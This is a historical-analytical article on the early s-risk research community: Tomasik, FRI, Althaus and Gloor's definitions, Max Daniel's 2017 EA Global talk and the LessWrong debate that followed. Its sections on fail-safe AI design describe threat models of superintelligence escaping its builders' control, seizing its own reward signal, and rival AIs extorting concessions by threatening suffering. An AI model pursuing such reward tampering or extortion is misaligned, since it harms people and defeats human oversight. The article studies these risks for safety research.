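# Max Daniel and the early s-risk research community at the Foundational Research Institute

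## The institute and its work on s-risks before the Boston talk, 2013 to early 2017

Max Daniel is a grantmaker and research manager in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Early in his career he ran the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a small research group that aimed to reduce s-risks. An s-risk, or suffering risk, is the risk of an event causing suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Other people had already developed the idea. Daniel matters to its history mainly because a talk he gave in Boston in June 2017 brought it to the wider effective altruism and AI safety communities.

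### Existential risk and suffering-focused ethics

S-risks took their name and much of their framing from existential risks. In *Existential Risks*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted disasters by scope (one person, a group, or all of humankind) and by intensity. He called a disaster endurable if people can recover from it or at least cope with the damage, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them for good. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction risk, the risk that humanity dies out, is one kind. Others include a civilisation that stagnates forever and one that slowly loses everything people now value. He defined all of them by what would be lost. A future full of misery could fall under the definition, but the scheme doesn't rank it as worse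 than an empty one.

That omission matters most to people who hold some form of suffering-focused ethics, moral views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), by the FRI researchers Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor, describes four reasons people hold such views. Some people think that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Others think it more important to make existing people happy than to create new happy people. A third group thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. The fourth view, with roots in Buddhism and Epicureanism, is that happiness is just the absence of suffering, so adding pleasure where nobody suffers achieves nothing. These views don't make extinction welcome, but they weaken the case for thinking that the loss of countless future happy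 lives is the worst thing that could happen.

### Tomasik's essays and the founding of FRI

Brian Tomasik had been posting essays on utilitarianism and suffering online since 2006. In December 2011 he wrote the first version of *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), in which he asked what would happen to the total amount of suffering if Earth's civilisation spread into space. He saw several ways it could grow. Colonists might seed other planets with wildlife, most of which dies in pain soon after birth. Scientists might run simulations detailed enough for the creatures in them to feel pain. Large AI systems might rely on "suffering subroutines", component programs similar enough to the pain processes in animal brains that they suffer. He also thought there might be sources nobody has yet imagined.

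Tomasik guessed that there was about a 70 percent chance that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevents, without counting happiness. He reasoned that life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of the energy its star radiates, so a civilisation that harvested more could run many orders of magnitude more computation. Total suffering would then rise unless very little of that computation involved suffering. Tomasik thought this would hold even if every planet within reach had suffering animals on it and the colonists set out to help them.

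Tomasik considered the objection that if humans don't colonise space, aliens might, and they might be less kind. He used invented numbers, valuing colonisation under human values at −0.5 and colonisation by an average alien civilisation at −1. If P is the probability that aliens would come, staying home is worth −P, so colonising is better if P is above 0.5. But evolutionary competition or a rogue AI might stop human values from guiding colonisation, and he valued that outcome at −1 too. If its probability is Q, colonisation from Earth is worth −Q − 0.5(1 − Q). At Q = 0.5 this is −0.75, so P has to exceed 0.75 for colonising to be better. Tomasik doubted that anyone could be that confident aliens would come. He also granted that other numbers would reverse the answer, and gave this as a main reason for his uncertainty about the whole question.

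Tomasik favoured compromise with those who want to colonise space over fighting them. He argued that somebody will develop the technology anyway, and that whoever does will end up with most of the power. In his view, people who care about suffering have a fair chance of getting part of what they want if they accept colonisation in exchange for precautions against suffering, but only a tiny chance of getting all of it if they resist. This preference for compromise became a standard part of FRI researchers' writing. The 70 percent figure is harder to date, because Tomasik kept revising the essay until July 2019.

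FRI dates from July 2013. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, Tomasik opened a Facebook poll on 11 July to name a new organisation that would research future suffering, and in October he left his job at Microsoft to concentrate on research. By the end of 2016, FRI was one of several projects of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Berlin-based organisation. EAF's *Our plans for 2017* lists it alongside a political campaign for animals and a scheme for raising donations from poker players. It is unclear whether FRI belonged to EAF or a predecessor from the start.

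### Althaus and Gloor's case for a separate category

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor established the term "s-risk" in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, published in September 2016. A footnote credits Tomasik with having "essentially coined the term", so their contribution was to define it and argue for it. The current version of the article, last edited in August 2019, defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to the future suffering that people should expect and can influence. An earlier version defined the amount as vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far, and Sotala and Gloor used that definition in 2017.

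An outcome can meet one definition and not the other. A civilisation spread over many galaxies, in which one person in a billion led a wretched life, might well contain more suffering than Earth's whole history. It would easily meet the earlier definition, but it would meet the later one only if that suffering were large compared with what one should have expected anyway.

Althaus and Gloor objected to treating such outcomes simply as existential risks, because that term lumps together events that lead to vast suffering and events that lead to extinction, and because many people used it to mean extinction alone. They also gave a case that the older term misses. Suppose the future holds 10^35 happy individuals and some event adds 10^25 unhappy ones, or one for every ten billion happy ones. Humanity has kept its potential, so there has been no existential catastrophe, yet the number of victims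 is enormous. The two categories therefore overlap, but neither contains the other.

The distinction matters in practice because work against extinction makes it more likely that there will be a future without reliably making that future better. Althaus and Gloor compared it to buying lottery tickets over all possible futures. A few tickets are utopias, many are mixed, and some contain suffering on an unprecedented scale. Whether the tickets are worth buying depends on the ratio of happiness to suffering one expects and on the "normative exchange rate", which is how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering. Someone who expects ten units of happiness for each unit of suffering should buy as many tickets as possible if they think one unit of happiness outweighs one of suffering, but should not want more tickets if they think it takes a hundred. Althaus and Gloor advised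 people who don't want more tickets to work on removing the worst ones and to cooperate closely with the people who buy them.

They accepted that, with happiness and suffering weighted equally, the future probably holds more happiness than suffering, "plausibly quite a bit" more. But they thought some prominent effective altruists were too optimistic, including some who had privately put the ratio at a million to one. They argued that people this confident were ignoring how little anyone knows about the far future, and also that s-risks are disjunctive. Each scenario may be improbable, but only one has to come true, and people tend to underestimate the probability that at least one of many things will happen.

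An obvious objection is that a powerful AI that might create suffering subroutines by accident might also create happy ones, and also in many different ways. Althaus and Gloor replied in a footnote that human ideas of what is valuable are complicated and easy to fall short of. Fewer of the possible arrangements of matter would therefore count as very good than as very bad, so accidents should produce very bad outcomes more often. This is a plausibility argument without an estimate, and it will persuade people more if they already give suffering some extra weight.

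The case for prioritising s-risks also rested on tractability and neglect. The tractability argument was that avoiding a class of terrible outcomes leaves much more room for error than creating a future with vast happiness and little suffering. Althaus and Gloor also knew of no organisation except their own that focused mainly on s-risks, though they credited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, two groups working on AI and existential risk, with valuable work on the subject. They explained the neglect largely by psychology, since people avoid thinking about horrors, and preventing extinction appeals to self-interest as well as altruism. They inferred that easy opportunities for progress probably remained. This inference is reasonable, but a problem may also be neglected because few people can see how to make progress on it, and in 2016 the institute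 had only preliminary proposals.

### Fail-safe measures for AI

Gloor had published most of those proposals three months before the article, in the report *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016). The report starts from the premise that many things have to go right for a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, to bring about a utopia. The right people have to build it. They need a method for giving it values and a satisfactory description of those values, and they may also need a correct theory of how such an agent should make decisions. Because there are so many conditions, Gloor argued that some effort should go into the cases where one of them fails. Gloor called these measures "fail-safe" in the modest sense that, if the builders lose control, the AI causes less suffering than it would have without the measures.

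Gloor distinguished three routes to a bad outcome. Builders may get exactly the AI they wanted but have bad aims, for example because they want to punish outsiders or don't care about minds unlike their own. They may have good aims but make a mistake, which he called a near miss. For example, the designers might specify beings and living conditions meant to be good for them, but an error makes the conditions bad, and the AI fills whole regions of the universe with such creatures. Or the AI may have goals that nobody intended, in which case suffering would be a by-product of subroutines, simulations of evolution, or war with other AIs.

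A near miss in AI safety, in which an AI almost has human values, could be worse than a complete failure. Such an AI has a reason to fill the universe with sentient beings, while an AI with no interest in them does not. Gloor conceded that FRI had spent too long on the general question of whether AI safety work was good or bad for reducing suffering. He thought it more useful to ask which parts of the field protect against the worst near misses.

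Gloor's argument about AIs with unintended goals was less intuitive, and he credited the underlying idea to the researcher Carl Shulman. Here the suffering comes from what the AI builds to achieve its goal. An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible would keep its simulations and worker programs to a minimum, because they use resources that could go into paperclips. An AI that only wants to protect a single paperclip has almost no other use for its resources, so it could devote galaxies to research and defence. Easily satisfied goals might therefore be more dangerous. Gloor concluded that safety work would be especially valuable for reinforcement learning systems, which are trained by reward, because such a system might seize control of its own reward signal and then have nothing to do but guard it. The argument has many steps, and the last assumes that the computations used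 to guard the signal could suffer, which is an open question about consciousness.

The most concrete proposal was a backup goal. Designers would give the AI layered goals, with a simpler and less ambitious one that takes over if the main one fails certain safety checks. Gloor acknowledged that this would be difficult, because people with different values would have to agree on the checks and the backup would have to start at the right moment. He also suggested that researchers run early experiments with harmless "dummy" goals, in case a system unexpectedly became very powerful during testing.

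Sotala and Gloor's paper carried this work into an academic journal, *Informatica*. The journal received it on August 31, 2017, after Daniel's talk, but its section on suffering caused by superintelligence reprints material from Gloor's report. New in the paper was a finer scale of severity. In a 2013 version of his grid Bostrom had included a "hellish" level beyond the terminal one, but he had placed no concrete outcomes under it. Sotala and Gloor filled it in, by analogy with the common belief that some fates are worse than death, and they separated three grades of outcome:

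- In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of the population suffers terribly, and the population is so large that this exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a net suffering outcome, more people at some point in time have predominantly unhappy lives than have happy ones.
- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the unhappy lives are in the majority even when one counts everybody who will ever live.

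Sotala and Gloor claimed that s-risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability, but the strength of that claim depends heavily on which grade of outcome one has in mind. A classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, would always reject the third grade but might accept either of the others if it allowed a larger number of happy lives. The third is also the hardest to establish as likely. The paper reports Shulman's argument that if pleasure and pain take the same energy to produce, even a slight general benevolence would lead to more pleasure than pain. It also reports the writer Ben West's view that people are "not evil, just lazy" and will drop cruel practices such as factory farming once something more efficient comes along. Neither argument does much to show that the first grade is unlikely, because it requires only a small unlucky fraction.

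The "cure" in the paper's title is the possibility that a superintelligence with good values could gain enough control to prevent suffering from other sources, such as ruthless economic competition or sadists using technology. Sotala and Gloor therefore recommended ordinary work on aligning AI with human values as well as fail-safe measures. They also noted that if an AI's backup goal were to reduce suffering, the obvious choice, a rival AI could extort concessions by threatening to cause suffering. Tobias Baumann took up this problem at FRI in 2018.

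### Daniel's post at the institute

Daniel appears in both AI papers only in the acknowledgements. Gloor thanked him and Caspar Oesterheld for contributing to the "ideas and scenarios" of the 2016 report, and Sotala and Gloor thanked him for feedback on the other paper. So he was in touch with the institute's research by June 2016 at the latest. By his own account he was working for EAF when he ran FRI, and in the written version of his talk, *S-risks* (2017), he calls FRI "the EA research group that I represent". His exact title and the dates he took over and left are unclear. The short biographies by Forethought and Open Philanthropy, which he joined later, list his master's degree in mathematics from Heidelberg and several other posts in effective altruism, but not his role running FRI.

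The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) opened its Berlin headquarters in 2016 and grew from 13 to more than 25 full-time positions. After a change of leadership, it was reviewing the direction of its projects. The EA Newsletter (2017) reported in January that Adriano Mannino, one of EAF's founders, had left the board. For FRI, EAF planned research on suffering-focused AI safety, suffering-focused ethics and how to set priorities under uncertainty. It also planned to encourage cooperation between people with different values within effective altruism. EAF expected to put most of its unrestricted donations into FRI and outreach.

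Daniel has no known research papers from his time at FRI before the talk. His listed posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, begin with the talk in June 2017. The next is a literature review on allocating funding at random, posted in November 2018.

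## Daniel's talk at EA Global Boston, June 2017

EA Global is the effective altruism movement's main conference series. At its Boston event in June 2017, Daniel argued to an audience mostly new to the idea of s-risks that these risks deserved some of the attention then going to extinction. There are two versions of the talk, one that Daniel wrote from his notes and FRI put on its website, and a transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum, Daniel's *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them* (2017), which includes audience questions. Both make largely the same argument, but some of the examples differ, and FRI's version makes a stronger claim about how likely s-risks are.

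### Greta and the map of risks

Daniel began with an episode of the British television series *Black Mirror*. In the story, people can copy a human mind and run it on a small, white, egg-shaped computer. Matt's job is to persuade these copies to run their owners' homes as virtual butlers. When one of them, Greta, refuses, Matt speeds up time for her so that she endures many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel said that events would almost certainly never happen in exactly this way, but that many plausible futures resemble the story or are worse.

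He described what these futures have in common using Bostrom's chart, which sorts risks by scope and severity. A fatal car crash is very severe but affects few people. Some fates are arguably worse for the victim, such as being tortured for the rest of one's life with no chance of escape. Daniel's real-world example was the battery chicken, whose life he said is so bad that it would be better not to bring it into existence. He said this was why it was good that most of the conference food was vegan.

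Daniel adapted the version of the chart in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Existential risks are in its upper right corner. Their severity is at least "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life, and they affect all or almost all future generations. Daniel put s-risks at the far ends of both axes, where scope is "cosmic" and severity is "hellish", a level Bostrom had left empty. He also changed what "cosmic" meant. Bostrom had in mind a disaster that stops intelligent or self-aware beings from ever arising in our part of the universe, whereas in Daniel's cosmic disasters such beings exist in vast numbers and suffer.

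Daniel acknowledged that his definition makes s-risks the worst existential risks, since it defines them as having the greatest scope and severity. The talk's title is therefore true by definition, and it leaves open whether anyone should work on s-risks.

### Whether s-risks are a kind of existential risk

Daniel introduced s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, separate from extinction risks. This classification fits the chart, but his verbal definition is looser. It requires "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", far more than Earth has seen so far, but does not limit how much happiness may exist alongside the suffering.

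A June 2019 update to the written version concedes the difficulty. If suffering filled a quarter of the universe and happiness filled the rest, the risk of that future would be an s-risk. But someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could say that humanity has reached its full potential and that no existential catastrophe has occurred. The case resembles Althaus and Gloor's example of 10^25 unhappy individuals among 10^35 happy ones.

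The answer depends on values because the concept of existential risk does. Bostrom counts a technologically advanced future as an existential catastrophe if it is "dismally" and irreversibly flawed, meaning that it allows only a small part of the value it could have had. He says that deciding this requires a value judgment. If the happiness and suffering in the divided universe are equally intense and count equally, it is worth 3/4 − 1/4, or half as much as a wholly happy universe, which is too much for it to be an existential catastrophe. If suffering counts three times as much, the value is 3/4 − 3/4 = 0, and the same future is an existential catastrophe. So Daniel's classification works best for people with suffering-focused views, but he was trying to reach people who don't hold them.

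In the forum post *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020), the user MichaelA called it a mistake to present s-risks either as a subset of existential risks or as entirely distinct from them. The post quotes a definition from Daniel's page that refers to suffering "on an astronomical scale", without the word "severe". By 2022 the page opened with the definition now in Althaus and Gloor's article, which compares the suffering with what one should expect anyway. Daniel's original definition still appears further down the page.

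Gloor explained the change in a comment on the post. The older definition could cover a galaxy-wide utopia in which people occasionally have headaches, and calling this an s-risk could suggest that the whole utopia ought to be prevented. It also covered cases that even people focused on suffering would not prioritize, which could make s-risks in general look unimportant. Daniel's definition in the talk excludes the headache case because it requires severe suffering. A disadvantage of the newer definition is that its threshold depends on how much suffering one expects, so two people with different expectations can disagree about whether the same event is an s-risk.

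### An argument Daniel rejected

Daniel defined s-risks as the worst risks, then warned his listeners against a quick argument for working on them: the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, s-risks are the worst risks, so the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks. He did not claim that anyone had made this argument, but he wanted to be clear that he wasn't making it.

Daniel mostly set aside the reading of the first premise as a moral principle that gives priority to the worst possible outcomes. He allowed that a person's values can give them strong or even decisive reasons to focus on s-risks, but he thought that no such principle was enough to support the argument on its own. If s-risks had a probability of zero, or if nobody could do anything about them, working on them would be pointless on any moral view. Bostrom had already criticised one such principle, maximin, which recommends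 the action with the best worst case. Because nobody can rule out extinction completely, people following maximin would act as if it were about to happen and enjoy themselves while they could.

Daniel argued that the premise, read as a claim about where effort does the most good, is false on nearly any set of values. Scope and severity measure only how bad an outcome would be if it happened. The value of working on it also depends on how probable it is, how tractable the problem is, and how neglected it is, meaning how few people are already working on it. Daniel spent the rest of the talk on these three questions and said that he could not settle them.

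### Two technologies and three routes

Daniel expected some listeners to find the subject absurd, since humans can't yet travel even to Mars. He said this had been his own first reaction. But people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, so they underestimate the probability of events that have never happened. He asked his listeners to look instead at two technologies that other people already had reasons to expect.

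One was artificial sentience, the capacity of a non-biological system to have experiences. Daniel said that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow for it in principle. He also pointed to whole brain emulation, a proposed technique for copying a brain in enough detail that a computer could do what the brain does. Researchers had published a roadmap for it. The other technology was superintelligent AI, which could make space settlement possible. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had already discussed how the two might combine badly, under the name "mindcrime".

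In the question session, somebody asked why anyone should care about an uploaded brain. Daniel answered with a thought experiment from the philosophy of mind. Replacing one of your neurons with a chip that does the same job doesn't seem to make you any less sentient. If you go on replacing neurons one at a time until the whole brain is silicon, it is hard to find a point at which other people should stop caring about you. The thought experiment supports concern for close copies of human brains, but it gives less support to concern for the other programs in Daniel's scenarios, which may have little in common with a brain.

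Daniel thought an s-risk could come about through accident or conflict, even though a universe full of suffering might seem too specific an outcome to occur unless somebody aimed for it. He considered evil intent the least plausible of the three routes, and very unlikely on this scale. He didn't expect anyone to build an AI whose final goal was suffering, or to create large numbers of suffering AIs on purpose.

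He gave two examples of accidents. The first sentient programs may be more like animals than people, and unable to tell anyone that they are suffering, so people could create enormous numbers of them without ever noticing their suffering. His other example was the paperclip maximiser, the standard illustration of a powerful AI with a goal that is neither good nor evil. To make more paperclips, it might simulate sentient beings for research, such as estimating how likely it is to meet aliens who would interfere with production. It might also create worker programs that learn through something like pain, as people learn not to touch a hot plate.

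An audience member asked why a superintelligence would make minds that suffer when it could make minds without good or bad feelings. Daniel replied that much of the recent success in AI came from systems that learn by trial and error, using signals about how well they are doing. He did not think that the systems of 2017 suffered much, but the same kind of design might still be in use when AI systems are more sentient. He added that people who can't feel pain struggle to avoid injury. This shows that pain is useful to animals, but animals could only evolve from what was available. A superintelligence could choose among many more designs, and it is unclear whether it would ever need one that involves pain.

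The third route is conflict, which the *Black Mirror* story illustrates. Matt doesn't value Greta's suffering and only wants her to obey. Similarly, agents competing for limited resources may do things that leave everybody worse off and cause suffering that none of them wanted. Daniel's historical example was war, which countries usually fight for strategic reasons and not for the sake of bloodshed. He pointed out that Greta's story is far too small to be an s-risk itself. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours adds natural s-risks, which Daniel's three routes leave out. In these, no agent causes the suffering. Wild animals suffering on many planets would be an example.

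### How likely s-risks are compared with extinction

Daniel concluded that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than human extinction caused by AI. He gave no probability for either and didn't say how large a gap would count as "much". In the spoken version, he said that one needs only a few assumptions beyond those that people worried about AI already make. He went further in the written version, saying that worrying about s-risks requires no new technology and no "qualitatively new feature", and that anyone who worries about existential risk from AI but not about s-risks has the burden of proof.

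The spoken version is easier to defend, because even familiar assumptions lower a probability when all of them have to hold. For an AI to cause human extinction, it only has to kill everyone. For the paperclip maximiser to cause an s-risk, three more things have to be true:

- Some of the programs it runs are sentient. Most philosophers may accept that artificial sentience is possible, but this is a weaker claim than that an AI would produce it while making paperclips.
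- The sentient programs suffer severely. They might instead feel nothing much, or feel pleasure.
- The suffering reaches a cosmic scale. This assumption costs the least, since a superintelligence would have reasons to gather resources from space, but the AI would also have to keep using such programs as it expanded.

If each of these has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, an s-risk by this route is about half as likely as AI extinction. At 30 percent each, it is less than 3 percent as likely. The 80 and 30 percent figures are invented, but nothing in the talk favours the higher one.

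Conflict and unnoticed suffering add to the total because they could also happen in futures where humanity survives. Suppose AI extinction has a probability of 10 percent, and the surviving futures have a 2 percent chance of containing an s-risk. Even with the 30 percent figures, s-risks would then be about a fifth as likely as AI extinction. Someone who thinks an s-risk would be many times worse than extinction could reasonably call this close enough. But the 2 percent is also a guess, and the result depends almost entirely on it. 80,000 Hours considers it plausible that s-risks are too unlikely for people to focus on, perhaps because people would have strong incentives to prevent them.

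Daniel's point about the burden of proof is fair against someone who accepts mindcrime and space settlement when discussing extinction but calls them absurd when discussing suffering. It doesn't work against someone who accepts that AI could kill everyone but doubts that its programs would feel anything. That person doubts an extra assumption, which Daniel has to defend.

In the written version, Daniel also responded to the charge that the argument is a form of Pascal's wager. Pascal considered the argument that one should obey religious commands however unlikely God's existence seems, because hell would be so bad. Daniel objected that this relies on one arbitrarily chosen collection of ancient books, which gives no reason to think one kind of hell more probable than another. He said that concern about s-risks starts from scientific theories and general knowledge about the world, from which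 one can form a probability distribution over possible futures. This is a real difference in method, but Daniel claimed only that such reasoning "could in principle" show that the probability of s-risks isn't negligible. If it turned out to be tiny, the case would again rest on multiplying a very small number by a very large one.

### What could be done

Daniel claimed only that reducing s-risks was "at least minimally tractable". His main evidence was that some people were already doing it. Since several of his scenarios begin with AI going wrong, some technical safety research and some AI policy work should reduce s-risks as well as extinction risks. But by Althaus and Gloor's lottery analogy, work on disaster shelters or pandemics makes humanity more likely to survive without preventing the worst futures.

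To show that safety work could target s-risks in particular, he used a deliberately simple example, which differs between the written and spoken versions. In the written version, designers make sure that a superintelligent AI shuts down by default after 1,000 years. This would do little against extinction, which could happen long before then, but it would end suffering that might otherwise last billions of years. In the spoken version, designers make sure that an AI that has escaped their control at least doesn't create additional sentient simulations or subprograms. This is closer to the fail-safe measures Gloor had proposed in 2016, and it would prevent the suffering from the start. It is also harder, because somebody would first have to work out which programs are sentient. Daniel admitted that it was probably hard to achieve in that form.

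In the spoken version he also suggested policies that make one dominant AI more likely than many competing ones, since competition drives the conflict route. He did not discuss the drawback that everything would then depend on the one AI's values. More broadly, he suggested strengthening international cooperation, which might prevent an AI arms race, and widening the range of beings that people care about, so that future decision-makers take artificial minds into account. He said that nobody yet understood very well how best to reduce s-risks, and that much of FRI's work was research on this question.

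Daniel addressed the possible worry that s-risks were too strange ever to attract funding. He said that ten years earlier most people had ridiculed or ignored the risks of superintelligent AI, or confused them with the *Terminator* films, and that Bill Gates had since endorsed a book about them. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and strange causes that never found support are harder to remember.

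Like Althaus and Gloor, Daniel argued that s-risks were neglected because other groups' safety work helped but only FRI focused on them. He said that for people who didn't intend to join FRI, s-risks were a reason to give AI more weight relative to other existential risks. Asteroids and pandemics could kill everyone, he argued, but were unlikely to lead to anything much worse than extinction, while AI could do both.

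### Listeners with other values

Little of this requires suffering-focused ethics. Daniel started from the premise that all plausible moral views count severe suffering as bad, other things being equal, and most of what followed concerned probabilities and opportunities. But how much priority s-risks deserve depends on how one weighs suffering against happiness, and he told the audience he did not expect to have convinced everyone.

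An audience member said that some beings might prefer to go on existing even if their experiences are mostly bad, and asked whether people working on s-risks would be making that choice for them. Daniel answered that, whatever one's own ethics, there are nearly always practical reasons to take the preferences of others into account. He also found it implausible that no amount of suffering could be worse than not existing, and asked whether people would choose an hour of sleep or an hour of torture. Most would choose sleep, but a sleeper wakes up and carries on with life. The comparison therefore shows that an hour without experience can be better than a terrible one, but it doesn't settle whether a whole life can be worse than none. When somebody asked what to do if people haven't solved moral philosophy before superintelligence arrives, Daniel said he thought it fairly likely that moral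 views would not converge, at least not in much detail.

Daniel therefore closed with an appeal for cooperation. He compared people who want to shape the far future to passengers in one vehicle crossing difficult country. The weather on the horizon ranges from a terrible thunderstorm to a beautiful summer day. Some passengers mainly want to avoid the storm, and others hope to reach the sunshine. Nobody can see far enough ahead to know where each road leads, but they can see who else is in the vehicle. Daniel suggested that they compare maps and find a way to handle their disagreements without running off the road.

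In replies to readers below the written version, he explained what this meant for his own choices. One reader asked whether he would have stopped life from evolving on Earth if he could. Daniel wrote that he was fairly confident that life so far had contained more bad than good, because of wild animal suffering, and that his best guess was that its long-run effects would not reverse this. He would still have let it evolve, because stopping it would have been terrible by many other people's standards, and he thought he should usually avoid doing serious harm to what others value. In another reply he said it would be a tragedy if some altruists worked to make extinction more likely and others to make it less likely, since their efforts would cancel out. Ideally the two sides would agree on a fair division of resources, though he doubted that they would ever manage more than an approximation.

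## How the effective altruism and AI safety communities responded, 2017 to 2018

Kaj Sotala posted a link to the written version of Daniel's talk on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people interested in AI risk, and it drew 106 comments. The user cousin_it called it "clearly the most important thing" they had read on the site in a long time. They reasoned that an s-risk could be more than a million times as bad as an x-risk without being a million times less probable, and asked why everybody shouldn't focus on s-risks from then on. Like many others in the discussion, cousin_it used "x-risk" mainly to mean extinction, a usage Althaus and Gloor had complained about in 2016.

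Daniel had not claimed this much. cousin_it compared only badness and probability, but Daniel had told his audience to consider tractability and neglectedness as well.

### What was new about the talk

The excitement puzzled another user, komponisto, who thought s-risks had been conventional wisdom on LessWrong all along. komponisto compared the excitement to the belief that nobody had thought about AI risk before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which summarised years of earlier discussion. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime contributor to the site, linked to conversations about astronomical suffering from 2012 onwards and asked cousin_it, "Didn't you realize this yourself back in 2012?"

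Sotala remembered the conventional wisdom differently. He recalled people on the site expecting that if AI went wrong, everybody would most likely die, and that the next most likely result was a future that went against human values even if it made people very happy. He had never seen anyone there conclude that s-risks needed dedicated research and work. komponisto granted that this conclusion might depend on assumptions that weren't conventional wisdom, and Sotala replied that he considered it one of the main contributions of Daniel's piece.

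But FRI had already published that conclusion. Althaus pointed out that the 2016 article had appeared on LessWrong in October of that year and seemed similar in content to the talk. He asked whether cousin_it had missed the article or the article had failed to explain the idea. cousin_it had seen similar articles, but said this was "the first one that shook me".

The user casebash attributed the difference to presentation. Some earlier writers had discussed the subject in terms of energy efficiency and used words like "computronium" (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible). "S-risk" was a catchy name for anyone who already knew "x-risk", and Althaus and Gloor hadn't put it in their title. casebash added that someone could read their summary, introduction and conclusion without learning that they thought s-risks much more important than x-risks.

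Gloor answered that they had deliberately written a balanced article. He was confident of that conclusion only for people who care much more about reducing suffering than about promoting happiness. He still found it worrying that neither the article nor his report on AI safety had convinced more people to be concerned about s-risks.

The talk therefore mostly gave LessWrong readers a clearer and blunter version of what FRI had already argued. Daniel's title is true by definition, as he told his audience, but casebash's comment suggests that its bluntness led some readers to take it as a claim about what to work on.

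Other readers disliked the presentation. One lost interest after scrolling a long way without finding a definition of s-risk, so Daniel added one at the top. Another, Lumifer, ridiculed the statement that s-risks are roughly as severe as factory farming, which Lumifer considered an efficient way to produce food. Tomasik explained that "severe" referred to how bad things are for each individual, and that the same sentence gave s-risks a larger scope. A third reader thought the passage still assumed an audience sympathetic to veganism, which Daniel had had in Boston but couldn't count on online.

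### Christiano's factor of a thousand

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the most detailed answer to cousin_it's question. He guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less probable than x-risks and that the available ways of reducing them were perhaps 10 times less effective. On these guesses, an s-risk would have to be 1,000 times as bad as an x-risk for the same amount of work on each to be equally valuable.

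If s-risks were a million times as bad, work on them would be 1,000 times as valuable. Christiano rejected this ratio but agreed that anyone who accepted it should be concerned mainly with s-risks. His guess about probability also conflicts with Daniel's claim that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction from AI. FRI's successor, the Center on Long-Term Risk, later moved towards Christiano's position, and its *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction.

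Christiano's warning about the ratio concerned a mistake in averaging. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that an s-risk is 2,000,000 times as bad as extinction and that the two are equally bad. The average of 2,000,000 and 1 is about a million. But if the same person asks how bad extinction is compared with an s-risk, the possible answers are 1/2,000,000 and 1, which average about 1/2, so an s-risk seems only about twice as bad as extinction. The first method puts the ratio far above Christiano's threshold of 1,000 and the second puts it far below, although the person's beliefs are the same.

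Christiano linked to a post by Tomasik on this problem, apparently *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*. In one of its examples, Jim has a fairly painless childhood but develops cancer at 23 and dies after months of suffering. A traditional utilitarian values his happiness at +10 and his suffering at −1. A utilitarian who gives more weight to suffering thinks Jim's suffering outweighs his happiness ten to one. Writing this second view as +10 and −100 makes the average of the two views' totals (9 − 90)/2 = −40.5, so Jim's life looks bad. Writing it as +0.1 and −1 makes the average (9 − 0.9)/2 = 4.05, so his life looks good. Both versions express the same moral view, because multiplying all of a theory's values by the same positive number doesn't change what it recommends.

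Tomasik preferred to treat competing moral views as factions in a parliament that bargain and divide resources among their projects. On this approach, someone torn between the two ratios above would give s-risks some of their effort but not necessarily all of it. The difficulty doesn't arise when the uncertainty is purely factual. Someone who has settled how to weigh suffering, and is unsure only how many beings a disaster would affect, can average in the usual way.

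cousin_it replied that Tomasik had written mostly about insects and quarks, and that large amounts of human suffering left much less room for moral uncertainty. That is a good reply if the victims are like humans. But some of Daniel's scenarios involve worker programs or simple artificial minds, whose moral weight is much harder to judge.

Christiano also doubted that most of Daniel's scenarios would produce "optimized" suffering, which somebody produces deliberately and as efficiently as possible. He thought that even someone who cared only about suffering should ignore every other kind. Conflict seemed to him the only scenario in the talk that could plausibly lead to optimized suffering. Gloor agreed in part. He expected AIs that almost have human values to be extremely bad compared with anything that exists today, but thought that most of the suffering they caused would be accidental and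 far from optimized.

The user tristanm also questioned the conflict route, arguing that a superintelligent AI that quickly gained control of everything would have no rivals to fight. Sotala replied that humans are superintelligent compared with chimpanzees and have still formed a civilisation with many competing powers. tristanm still thought that a sudden jump in AI capability would probably leave a single winner. If so, the argument for s-risks depends more on accidents, which Christiano considered the least important scenarios.

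### Whether suffering is easier to create than happiness

cousin_it pictured the possible superintelligent AIs as a landscape. Most lie on a flat plain and simply kill everyone. A tall, thin peak stands for AIs that fulfil human values, and around it lies a much deeper pit of AIs that come close but cause enormous suffering. If builders aiming for the peak are more likely to land in the pit, cousin_it would rather have the plain.

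Lumifer objected that an AI that tortures people is the opposite of one that helps them, so there is no reason to expect the two designs to be close together. Another user pointed out that the two programs could differ by one minus sign. This shows that such a mistake is possible, but not how often designers would make it without noticing.

The landscape argument also depends on the pit being deeper than the peak is high. cousin_it argued that pain is an internal state, while human values partly concern the outside world and should therefore take more to satisfy. Althaus repeated the 2016 article's argument that there are more ways for a future to turn out very bad than very good. He added that even untalented writers can invent a convincing dystopia, but hardly anyone can describe a utopia in detail.

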